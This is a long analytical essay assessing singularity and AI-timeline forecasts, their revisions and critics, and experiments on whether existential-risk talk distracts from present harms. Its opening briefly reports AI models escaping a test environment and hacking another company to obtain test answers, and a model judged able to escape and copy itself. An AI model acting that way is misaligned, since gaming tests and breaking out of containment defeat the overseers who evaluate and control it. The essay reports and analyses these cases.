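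Two developments resemble events that the scenario places in January 2027, when OpenBrain withholds a model because it is dangerous and its safety team finds that the model could escape by hacking and copy itself. Anthropic held back its Mythos model in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, though it later gave some customers an equally powerful one. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. This second match is only partial, because the models did this to get the answers to the test and OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards.

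Other entries have a deadline of 31 December, including a 30% rise in the stock market over the year. The authors didn't name an index, so people could disagree about whether even this forecast came true.

### A curve that always reaches infinity

The dates in the scenario came partly from a mathematical model. A computational physicist who writes online as titotal examined the model's equations and code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025).

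The simpler version of the model starts with tasks that take a person 15 minutes, which AI systems could then do with 80% success. The length doubles in 4.5 months. The forecasters put about 40% of their confidence in steady doubling and another 40% in a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. On that curve the doublings take 4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.65 months and so on. Infinitely many of them add up to 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. If t is the number of months since the start, the length of task is

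H = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

This has the same form as the population formula that reached infinity on 13 November 2026. It gives these values, before the model adds any further speed-up from AI doing research:

| Months from the start | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 9,900 hours |
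| 45 | 256 hours | infinite |

titotal's main objection is that the infinity arrives after 45 months whatever the starting length. One reader reran the authors' simulation with a start of 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. titotal also fitted two different curves almost equally well to the same 11 data points. One became infinite by 2030, while the other had reached only a few months.

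A separate problem was that people mistook a widely shared graph for the model's prediction. The model hadn't produced the graph, and Lifland agreed that it didn't represent the model. Actual progress in 2025 was 1.04 times the pace of a central model run, but only 0.66 times the pace of the graph. The close match with the model doesn't answer titotal's criticism, because the two curves in the table differ by only a fifth after one year.

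Lifland accepted several corrections but defended the model as the "least bad" one available. He argued that publishing it let others see where the dates came from and improve on them. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* also finds that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. These are good reasons to publish a model, but they don't justify giving 40% weight to a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date.

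Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) later conceded much of this in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, writing that forecasting from task lengths has "huge weaknesses", partly because different curves can give vastly different dates. They now prefer to forecast from coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. They assume that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift needed to automate coding at 20. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

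This formula never gives an infinite value, but the date it predicts is sensitive to the starting value. The date moves to autumn 2027 with the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's employees reported in a survey, and to spring 2030 with Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04.

### Moving the date

The authors have revised their forecasts several times:

| When | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 is the most likely year for a superhuman coder |
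| July 2025 | The model's median date moves back by a year and a half |
| February 2026 | Even odds of automated coding by 2029 (Kokotajlo) or the early 2030s (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo moves to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead), January 2030 (Lifland) |
| November 2026 | All expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless people deliberately slow AI down |

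The rows aren't exactly comparable, because "automated coding" now means that a company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), following the *Guardian*, reported in January that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast to a later date. Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that he had moved it earlier again.

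A forecaster can honestly move a predicted date back year after year. If they think an invention has a 5% chance of arriving each year, then as long as it hasn't arrived, the date by which it is as likely as not to arrive stays about 13 and a half years away. But at 5% a year, the chance of it not arriving within 30 years is only 21%, so a wait that long should make the forecaster doubt the 5%. The delay worsens a forecaster's record if the old forecasts are kept and other people score them, but not if the forecaster replaces them without comment.

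Honest revisions should also be hard to predict. If Kokotajlo knows that next year's evidence will persuade him to choose a later date, he should choose it now. Revisions that always go in one direction suggest that the forecaster is protecting a belief or reacting too slowly to evidence. His dates moved later and then earlier, which is a good sign, but six forecasts are too few to prove much.

In February 2026, the authors also said they would revise their forecast by measuring how fast events were moving relative to the scenario and stretching or shrinking the remaining schedule to match. The scenario's takeoff begins 21 months after publication and ends after 33. At 65% of the scenario's pace, these become 32 and 51 months, which puts the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. They listed what they would watch during 2026, including studies of how much AI speeds up AI research. METR's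 assessment was one of these, so they chose the evidence for November's revision before seeing it.

The authors disclosed a weakness in that revision. Even Kokotajlo's version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one METR's figures imply. For one of their new forecasts, they kept only the model's runs that match the speed-up, and got a median date of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. But the speed-up was so unlikely under the model that it is also a reason to distrust the model, including the few runs that matched. The simpler methods give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

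If *AI 2027* proves wrong, its authors would lose some of their reputation, since they are known for forecasting. Betting is harder to arrange. A reader who offered a bet on the Effective Altruism Forum conceded that it wouldn't suit people who are certain of doom or utopia soon after human-level AI, because they would expect to have no use for the winnings. A sceptic can solve this problem by paying the believer now and collecting a larger sum later if the world is still going on as usual.

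### "The Gentle Singularity"

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) announced that "the takeoff has started". The essay appeared in June 2025, two months after *AI 2027*, and contains far fewer numbers:

| Claim | Can anyone check it? |
|---|---|
| 2026 will likely bring systems that can "figure out novel insights" | Yes, and it was right. AI systems have since proved famous open conjectures |
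| 2027 may bring robots that can do tasks in the real world | Hardly. "May" allows for none, and factory robots already do such tasks |
| One person will get much more done in 2030 than in 2020 | Yes, if people agree on a measure and on how much is "much more" |
| The cost of intelligence should eventually approach the cost of electricity | It has a measure but no date, so it can't fail |
| Intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s | It has a date but no amount |
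| "We are past the event horizon" | No. Altman gives no sign by which to recognise one |

Altman deserves credit for the prediction about 2026, but he didn't say how original an insight had to be, so a trivial one might have counted. Newspapers tend to make such statements firmer. For example, The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism* reports that he expected working robots to be "commonplace by 2027", a real prediction that Altman didn't make.

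He also hedges his forecast for the 2030s in both directions, so it would fit almost any decade. He writes that the 2030s "may not be wildly different" in the most important ways, but will probably be wildly different from any earlier time in other very important ways.

In his account of the takeoff, progress follows one smooth exponential curve. Like Kurzweil's curve, it has no date that stands out, so its shape can't show that a takeoff started in 2025.

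Altman made a more useful prediction in October 2025, when he described an automated AI researcher by March 2028 as an internal goal that OpenAI might completely fail to reach. By June 2026, according to Shivam, he was saying that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. The date is the same, but the second version is easier to satisfy. He may only have been speaking loosely, but a forecaster can back away from a prediction by weakening the predicted event as well as by postponing it.

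### Announcing that it has arrived

Several executives have since declared that the singularity is here. Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, made the most precise announcement. In their August letter to investors, quoted in *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026), they wrote that the world entered the singularity on 1 January 2026.

Stripe supplied figures to support this. Incorporations through its service more than doubled, and sign-ups rose by 50% in a year, its biggest increase ever. The typical business that joined in 2026 was earning 50% more than its 2025 counterpart had at the same stage. Anyone with Stripe's records could check these numbers, but the letter came eight months after the event, and the founders hadn't named a threshold beforehand. Some of the growth may also be specific to Stripe. Kahn cites an analysis of census data in which one-person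 firms increased by 20% while larger new firms stayed roughly flat. That is a notable change in how people start businesses, but it isn't evidence of greater-than-human intelligence.

Marcus objects that none of the executives has defined "singularity". He tries several definitions, including technology beyond human control, people merging with machines and Good's ultraintelligent machine, and finds that the world meets none of them. This argument is stronger than his point about companies rehiring staff, because machines could be improving themselves rapidly while many employers still needed people.

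Bostrom thinks people might cross the threshold without noticing, as someone falling into a large black hole would notice nothing at its horizon. If so, ordinary life in 2026 is not evidence for or against the announcements. Bostrom also says today's AI lacks the ability to keep learning from its work. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes him comparing it to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". Researchers can test whether a system has this ability.

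### Whether the numbers reach the singularity

*AI 2027* comes closer than these announcements to making the singularity itself testable. Its last milestone requires machines to be much better than the best human at every cognitive task, so a single task at which a person still does as well would show that the date was missed. Its authors, unlike Good, also limited how long the transition could take. In the scenario, AI goes during 2027 from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing everyone at every cognitive task, and they thought this could plausibly take up to five times as long. If people still outperform machines at some cognitive task more than five years after AI could do most of that job, the result will fall outside their range.

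The numbers are much less useful for testing the claim that human affairs will change beyond recognition. The scenario has two endings, one in which people slow down and keep control and one in which they race ahead and lose it, so neither outcome would count against the scenario as a whole. The authors also warned that their forecast was much less well grounded after the end of 2026, when they were no longer mostly extending existing trends.

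Like Kurzweil's successes with gadgets, correct predictions about revenue or benchmarks are weak evidence of an explosion. The progress multiplier is a better test because it measures the feedback itself. In the scenario, it reaches 10 by June 2027 and 50 by September. If it stays near 2 throughout 2027, the explosion will not have happened on schedule, even if the scenario's stock market predictions all come true.

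## Whether singularity talk discourages concrete analysis

Numbers and deadlines make a singularity forecast easier to score, but some critics think that even precise forecasts do harm. They say the forecasts draw attention away from existing technologies and from the people who own them, use them or are made worse off by them. This is an empirical claim, so it also needs evidence.

### Carrico's critique

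Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric at the University of California, Berkeley, developed the fullest version of the charge. In *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains*, Carrico (2013) starts by arguing that technology in general does not exist. He sees only particular devices and techniques, which people pay for, regulate, repair or throw away, and which help some people more than others. He quotes C. S. Lewis, who warned that what we call "Man's power" over nature is a power that some people hold and may or may not let others profit from.

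If there is no such thing as technology in general, it can't accelerate. Carrico accepts that some research programmes speed up, but says that others slow down or disappear. He thinks talk of general acceleration makes political choices look inevitable. Automation, for example, was supposed to give everyone more leisure, but in his account most of the gains went to the rich because workers lacked strong unions and governments lacked progressive taxes. He also describes US senators who cite futurists on rising lifespans as a reason to raise the retirement age, although manual workers' lifespans have risen much less than the forecasts suggest.

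His last step concerns what he calls superlative futurology, meaning forecasts that inflate real techniques into promises of superintelligence, endless life and abundance. Carrico (2007), in *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology*, matches each promise with an ordinary problem and an attribute of God:

| Ordinary problem | Superlative promise | Attribute of God |
|---|---|---|
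| Reliable knowledge, secure networks, usable software | Superintelligence | Knows everything |
| Medical research and access to healthcare | Endless life | Can do anything |
| Public welfare and the sharing of scarce goods | Superabundance | Is perfectly good |

On this view, the promise gets its plausibility from the ordinary problem and its emotional force from the religious idea. People who might have argued about health insurance argue about immortality instead. In a reply to the transhumanist Giulio Prisco, published by IEET, Carrico argues that such talk deranges urgently needed public deliberation, feeds irrational fears and fantasies, encourages faith-based groups, suits people who already hold power, and shows in extreme form what is wrong with mainstream ideas of progress. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, make a similar complaint about writers who treat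 artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an alchemy that will dissolve the faults of human institutions.

Carrico's first step is too strong. Economists can measure productivity across a whole economy without believing in "technology as such". Nordhaus used such measures to test for acceleration and mostly didn't find it, which supports Carrico's conclusion but not Carrico's reason for it.

Carrico also made a prediction of his own, that Moore's law was no more likely to produce a superintelligent AI soon than a growing pile of sand was. No superintelligence has arrived, so his literal claim has not been proved wrong. But cheaper computing turned out to matter a great deal, and anyone who relied on the comparison in 2013 would have been badly surprised by machines that prove famous conjectures. His question about who benefits is still a good one, and it applies to those machines too.

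### How an "if" disappears

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann described a related mistake in *If and Then* (2007), an article on the ethics of nanotechnology. A writer begins with a speculation, such as "if machines could read our thoughts", and continues with a demand, such as "then we must decide now who may use them". By then the writer is treating the speculation as a fact that needs a response. Nordmann thought that people have a limited capacity for ethical concern and shouldn't use it on futures they have no good reason to expect.

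"If P, then Q" gives no reason to believe Q without a reason to believe P. Carrico's senators overlook this when they plan for long lives that most workers don't yet have, and so does anyone who takes Good's first ultraintelligent machine for granted.

Nordmann's argument doesn't show that people should ignore every unproven "if". Suppose a disaster has a 5% chance of happening and would do 1,000 units of harm. Its expected harm is 50 units, which is more than a guaranteed harm of 20 units. Treating the 5% chance as a certainty exaggerates the danger, but treating it as zero is also a mistake.

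The philosopher Huw Price used this kind of reasoning against a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. One of his examples is the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which killed seven people. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. For a technology that might endanger everyone, Price suggests a limit closer to commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights.

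An obvious weakness of this principle is that anyone could claim attention by describing a bigger disaster. Price replies that leading AI scientists give probabilities that are far from tiny. That answers the objection only if their estimates are at least somewhat reliable, and AI researchers have been poor at forecasting their own field. Still, their estimates could be too low as well as too high, so their poor record doesn't justify assuming that the risk is negligible.

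### TESCREAL

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that a family of ideologies drives the race to build AGI. The letters stand for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (the hope of spreading minds through space), Rationalism (an online movement for better reasoning in which Yudkowsky is a central figure), effective altruism (the use of evidence to do the most good) and longtermism (the view that people in the far future matter greatly). They trace the bundle to the 20th-century eugenics movement and say it directs money and talent towards an imagined utopia while AI companies exploit workers, reproduce discrimination and concentrate power.

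Some of the historical claims are right. The founders of the AI company DeepMind, for instance, met Peter Thiel, one of their first major investors, through the 2010 Singularity Summit. But the label covers both people who want to build AGI as fast as possible and people, including Yudkowsky, who want governments to stop it. And an idea's origins don't show whether it is true. Eugenicists also contributed a lot to modern statistics, and its methods still work.

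Gebru and Torres have a stronger argument about testing. Engineers can test a translation program because they can specify what it is for. Nobody can write a comparable specification for a machine meant to do everything, so nobody can show that it is safe for its intended use. Gebru and Torres recommend building systems with a defined purpose. Evaluators can test a general model on many separate tasks, but they will always leave out some of the ways people use it.

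### Comparisons with religion

Some writers who compare belief in the singularity with religion mean that believers lack evidence. In *Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic* (2012), Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello treat the singularity as they would a miracle, since both are important events that nobody present has seen. They find neither a sound argument nor observations that would justify believing in it. They conclude that believers are fideists, people who rely on faith, but they explicitly don't conclude that the singularity won't happen.

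This charge is serious, but it can become outdated. In 2012, nobody had measured AI speeding up AI research. Someone who now expects an intelligence explosion because of METR's assessment of Anthropic may be reading too much into that assessment, but isn't relying on faith alone.

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci finds that the popular books of Moravec and Kurzweil share a pattern with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which a troubled world gives way to a perfect one and the faithful receive new bodies. He also argues that such stories bring AI research prestige and money.

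The predictions' resemblance to an apocalypse story is not evidence for or against them. A nuclear war would also fit the pattern, with fire from the sky and the end of the old world, and nuclear weapons exist. At most, the resemblance weakens one kind of evidence. If people find a story attractive whether or not it is true, its popularity is a poor reason to believe it. The resemblance does not affect evidence from measurements of computing power or research speed.

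In *Software Immortals* (2012), the philosopher Diane Proudfoot suggests that hopes of uploading may help people cope with the fear of death, as religious hopes do. Researchers could test this by, for example, checking whether people become more confident about uploading after being reminded that they will die. The comparison of forecasters' ages with the dates they predicted for human-level AI showed no sign that fear of death motivated them, but it didn't cover uploading.

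### Replies from the other side

Michael Anissimov, the blogger who listed Kurzweil's mistakes about 2009, agreed with the description in his reply to Carrico. He said that superlongevity, superintelligence and superabundance perfectly summed up what people want and need, and that they were very hard to achieve but seemed inevitable as long as civilisation keeps progressing and avoids disaster.

Carrico replied that if Anissimov only wants better medicine, software and manufacturing, almost everyone agrees with him and he doesn't need a movement. If he wants something else, Carrico argued, he is using the good name of ordinary science to promote it. This overlooks people who share a cancer doctor's goal of longer healthy lives but think governments should spend far more on the biology of ageing, which is an ordinary disagreement about budgets. Anissimov's phrase "seemingly inevitable" is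 harder to defend, because it is the talk of destiny that Carrico complained about.

Eden, who proposed the three-part definition of a singularity, complained that ridicule shuts down debate on the subject. Carrico's writing partly supports this complaint. Carrico calls singularitarians "Robot Cults" who await a "Robot God", and a reader who enjoys the insult may not notice that it does not address Good's argument. But Carrico also gives reasons for his criticism, and complaining about his tone does not answer them.

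Seth Baum, a risk researcher, warned in *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018) that companies could promote doubt about superintelligence to avoid regulation, much as tobacco companies promoted doubt about the dangers of smoking. He saw little of this at the time. The *Nature* editorial makes the opposite accusation, that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. Each claim could be true of some firms, but neither would show whether superintelligence is possible. Lobbying records and internal documents could show which argument a company uses.

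The defenders' best reply to the charge of distraction is the concrete work that came out of their worries. METR, for example, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and produced measurements of the company's research that sceptics can also use. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists associated with Princeton University, reject the idea of an imminent superintelligence, but they credit technical safety research with many useful ideas for controlling AI, such as using simpler, more reliable systems to oversee more capable ones.

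### What displaced attention would look like

Critics and defenders can both point to examples, so the charge needs a test. Attention could move in several places:

| Place | What would support the charge |
|---|---|
| Public opinion | People who read about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, become less worried about present harms |
| News | Stories about catastrophe replace stories about matters such as discrimination and surveillance |
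| Funding | Donors who begin to support work on catastrophic risk cut their grants for work on present harms |
| Legislation | Lawmakers drop or weaken bills on present harms to make room for bills on catastrophe |

Total coverage alone can't show whether attention to catastrophe reduces attention to discrimination. Reporting on both could double because AI is in the news, even if catastrophe took up space that discrimination would have had. Researchers need a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, which experiments provide.

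### The headline experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 each in the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 in the United States. One group read five headlines about existential risk from AI, each with a short introduction. Other groups read about immediate risks or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much each would matter.

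These are the effects of the existential-risk headlines:

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not measured | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not measured | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

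After correction for the large number of tests, only the first row and the +0.18 clearly differ from zero. The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe and, if anything, of causing immediate harm too. In the third study, participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

Only the −0.42 result supports the charge. It narrowly missed significance after the correction, and the larger third study didn't replicate it. Averaging the two studies gives a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, so if the headlines do reduce concern about the impact of present harms, the effect is probably small.

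The article's title is firmer than its findings, which Hoes and Gilardi describe in the text as no "consistent evidence" of distraction. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and calls the charge simply untrue. But participants gave their ratings after reading a handful of headlines, and years of coverage might have a different effect. A rating scale is also a weak test of displacement, because a person can give every risk a ten, whereas time and money are limited. Giving people £10 to divide between two charities, one working on each kind of risk, would be more revealing.

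The results for the existential group also come from a comparison with people who read no headlines. The charge is that doomsday stories replace stories about present harms, so a comparison with people who read about those harms is more relevant.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect evidence in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern about AI rises when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They also say that talk of extinction has not led to sustained public action. Trippenbach works for a foundation that wants to mobilise the public, so they are conceding the failure of a message they might have wanted to work. A message that barely moves people is unlikely to distract them much, though it may still have wasted campaigners' time.

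### News, money and law

Studies of public opinion may miss the effects of singularity talk. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says that the experiments count against a simple effect on individuals but leave open whether such talk affects political agendas, funding, expertise and regulation. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

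*WHO and artificial intelligence*, a study of the World Health Organization, separates "strong" narratives, which include superintelligence and the singularity, from "weak" ones, which describe specific applications. Researchers could count both kinds in news and official documents before and after a sudden event, such as the statement on extinction that AI scientists and executives signed in May 2023. If reporting on specific applications fell compared with reporting on another technology, that would support the charge. Hoes and Gilardi cite research on British headlines in which alarming coverage often matched existential themes, but this shows only that such stories were common.

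There is little evidence about the effect on funding. In November 2023, the week of Britain's AI safety summit, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for AI in the public interest, including work on rights and AI's effects on workers. So funding for present concerns could grow while catastrophe was in the headlines. Nobody knows how much the foundations would have given without the summit, and the publicity may have helped.

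Laws don't show a simple trade-off either. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans some present uses, such as social scoring, regulates others, such as hiring, and imposes separate duties on developers of the most powerful general models. In 2025 California passed a law on catastrophic risks and another on companion chatbots within weeks of each other. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, although it didn't rule out catastrophe.

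Some evidence for the charge also comes from Britain. More than 100 organisations and individuals signed an open letter complaining that the 2023 summit had left out the communities and workers whom AI affects most. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias. The institute's focus clearly narrowed, but ministers gave national security and crime as the reasons, and few people need to believe in a singularity to worry about those. A study that followed staff and budgets across several such bodies would be better evidence than any of these examples.

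### AI as a normal technology

Critics who ask for concrete analysis should be able to describe it, and Narayanan and Kapoor do so in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, the same month *AI 2027* appeared. They call AI "normal" in the sense that it is comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect very large effects. They reject the view of AI as a separate species that will outgrow human control.

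"AI as Normal Technology" splits progress into four stages: researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, people start to use the products, and organisations slowly change to take advantage of them. Each stage has its own speed limit. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because the large gains came only when they rebuilt their factories around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for at most 3.5% of working hours.

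One of their cases shows how much a claim about "AI in medicine" can leave out. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own checks but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly repeating the doctor's diagnosis. Finding that error required examining one product, its data and the people using it, and a curve of benchmark scores would not have revealed it.

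Narayanan and Kapoor also ask how much power people give AI instead of how intelligent it is. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying, monitoring and checking what AI does. They think people can influence AI's effects mostly through how they deploy it. The legal journal Jotwell points out that their argument against drastic safety laws doesn't extend to laws about deepfakes, misinformation, lost jobs or environmental damage.

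### The predictions it risks

A worldview can make concrete claims about hospitals and still be impossible to refute. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, says their thesis seems "almost tautological" to many readers and is "as much a prescription as a prediction". It also says that a breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't make anyone doubt the thesis, because the thesis is about how fast AI affects the world, not how fast its abilities improve. That position is consistent, but it means that most of the evidence that arrives quickly can't be used to test the thesis.

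Kapoor and Narayanan did commit themselves to a test in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), a joint statement with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, three of the people behind *AI 2027*. The statement defines strong AGI as systems that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. It says that if someone develops and deploys such systems within ten years, the normal-technology view has failed or is no longer useful.

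| Prediction | Who made it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events | Narayanan and Kapoor | Close to a decision. The best systems roughly match top humans |
| AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests | Narayanan and Kapoor | Unresolved. Researchers can't ethically run the most decisive tests |
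| AI will spread slowly in work where mistakes are costly, and economic effects will take decades | Narayanan and Kapoor | Holding so far, with no break in American labour productivity by July |
| AI may match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | Both sides | On course, though "may" can't fail |
| In early 2029, AI will still be unable to discover new science independently | Both sides | Already wrong if mathematics counts as science |

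The last prediction failed fastest, less than a year after it was made, when OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results from its model. Both sides had underestimated what AI could do, including the one readers had thought extravagant.

### Can machines out-forecast people?

The prediction about forecasting is the most useful one because people can score it soon. It assumes that elections and wars involve a lot of chance, and that skilled humans are already close to the best accuracy anyone could reach. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, discusses it in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 blog post. He disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor in general but couldn't find a decisive argument against them here. He thinks they may be right about persuasion as well if AI reaches the level of the best human forecasters and stops, but that people should expect AI to pass the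 best humans in other skills if its forecasting keeps improving. He expects to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

Human and AI forecasters' results have been close so far. In Metaculus's spring tournament of about fifty questions, humans took the first two places and an AI came third. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions drawn from prediction markets.

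The institute last collected the superforecasters' answers in 2024 and has used statistics to extend the comparison since then. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this measures improving machines against a human baseline that stays fixed. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute lists the same weakness among its own caveats and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Another problem, raised in *The copier line*, is that forecasters on the market questions could see the market's price. Of the 527 forecasters, 442 scored worse than that price and none demonstrably beat it, so a program that simply copied the price would have looked very skilled.

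Parity doesn't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't "meaningfully outperform" people. But they allow the humans to work in teams with "simple automated tools", and the later guide adds that progress in AI can improve both sides of the comparison. If the humans may consult the best AI forecaster, they can always match it by copying its answer, and the prediction can't fail. For a fair test, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to specify the permitted tools and the margin that counts as meaningful before the new results come in.

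### Slow for whom?

The dispute about speed has a similar problem. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* cites Grok to counter the claim that safety concerns slow adoption. After Grok's "MechaHitler" episode, which followed an untested update, its owners soon put it back online, and millions of people kept asking it for facts. This shows that a company can be reckless with a very popular product. It doesn't refute a prediction that adoption will be slow for tasks with serious consequences, such as those in medicine or criminal justice, where regulators and lawyers get involved, unless answering the public's questions is also such a task. It probably should count as one, in which case the prediction needs a list of the tasks it covers.

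oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people, herself included, would like it to be true. Sceptics say the same about the singularity, and the answer is the same in both cases, which is that a comforting belief may still be correct.

The harder challenge comes from inside the AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that the field was nowhere close to AI that improves itself, and conceded that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if this happened. METR's estimate that AI now accounts for most of a doubling in Anthropic's progress makes "nowhere close" hard to defend. But they also predicted that AI research would be automated gradually, which fits what METR found. And they argue that no improvement in a system's design can speed up a drug trial, a court or a hospital that is changing its routines. They could therefore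 be wrong about a laboratory that went through something like Good's explosion and still be right about nearly everyone else, because output per worker outside the laboratory could stay on its old trend for years.
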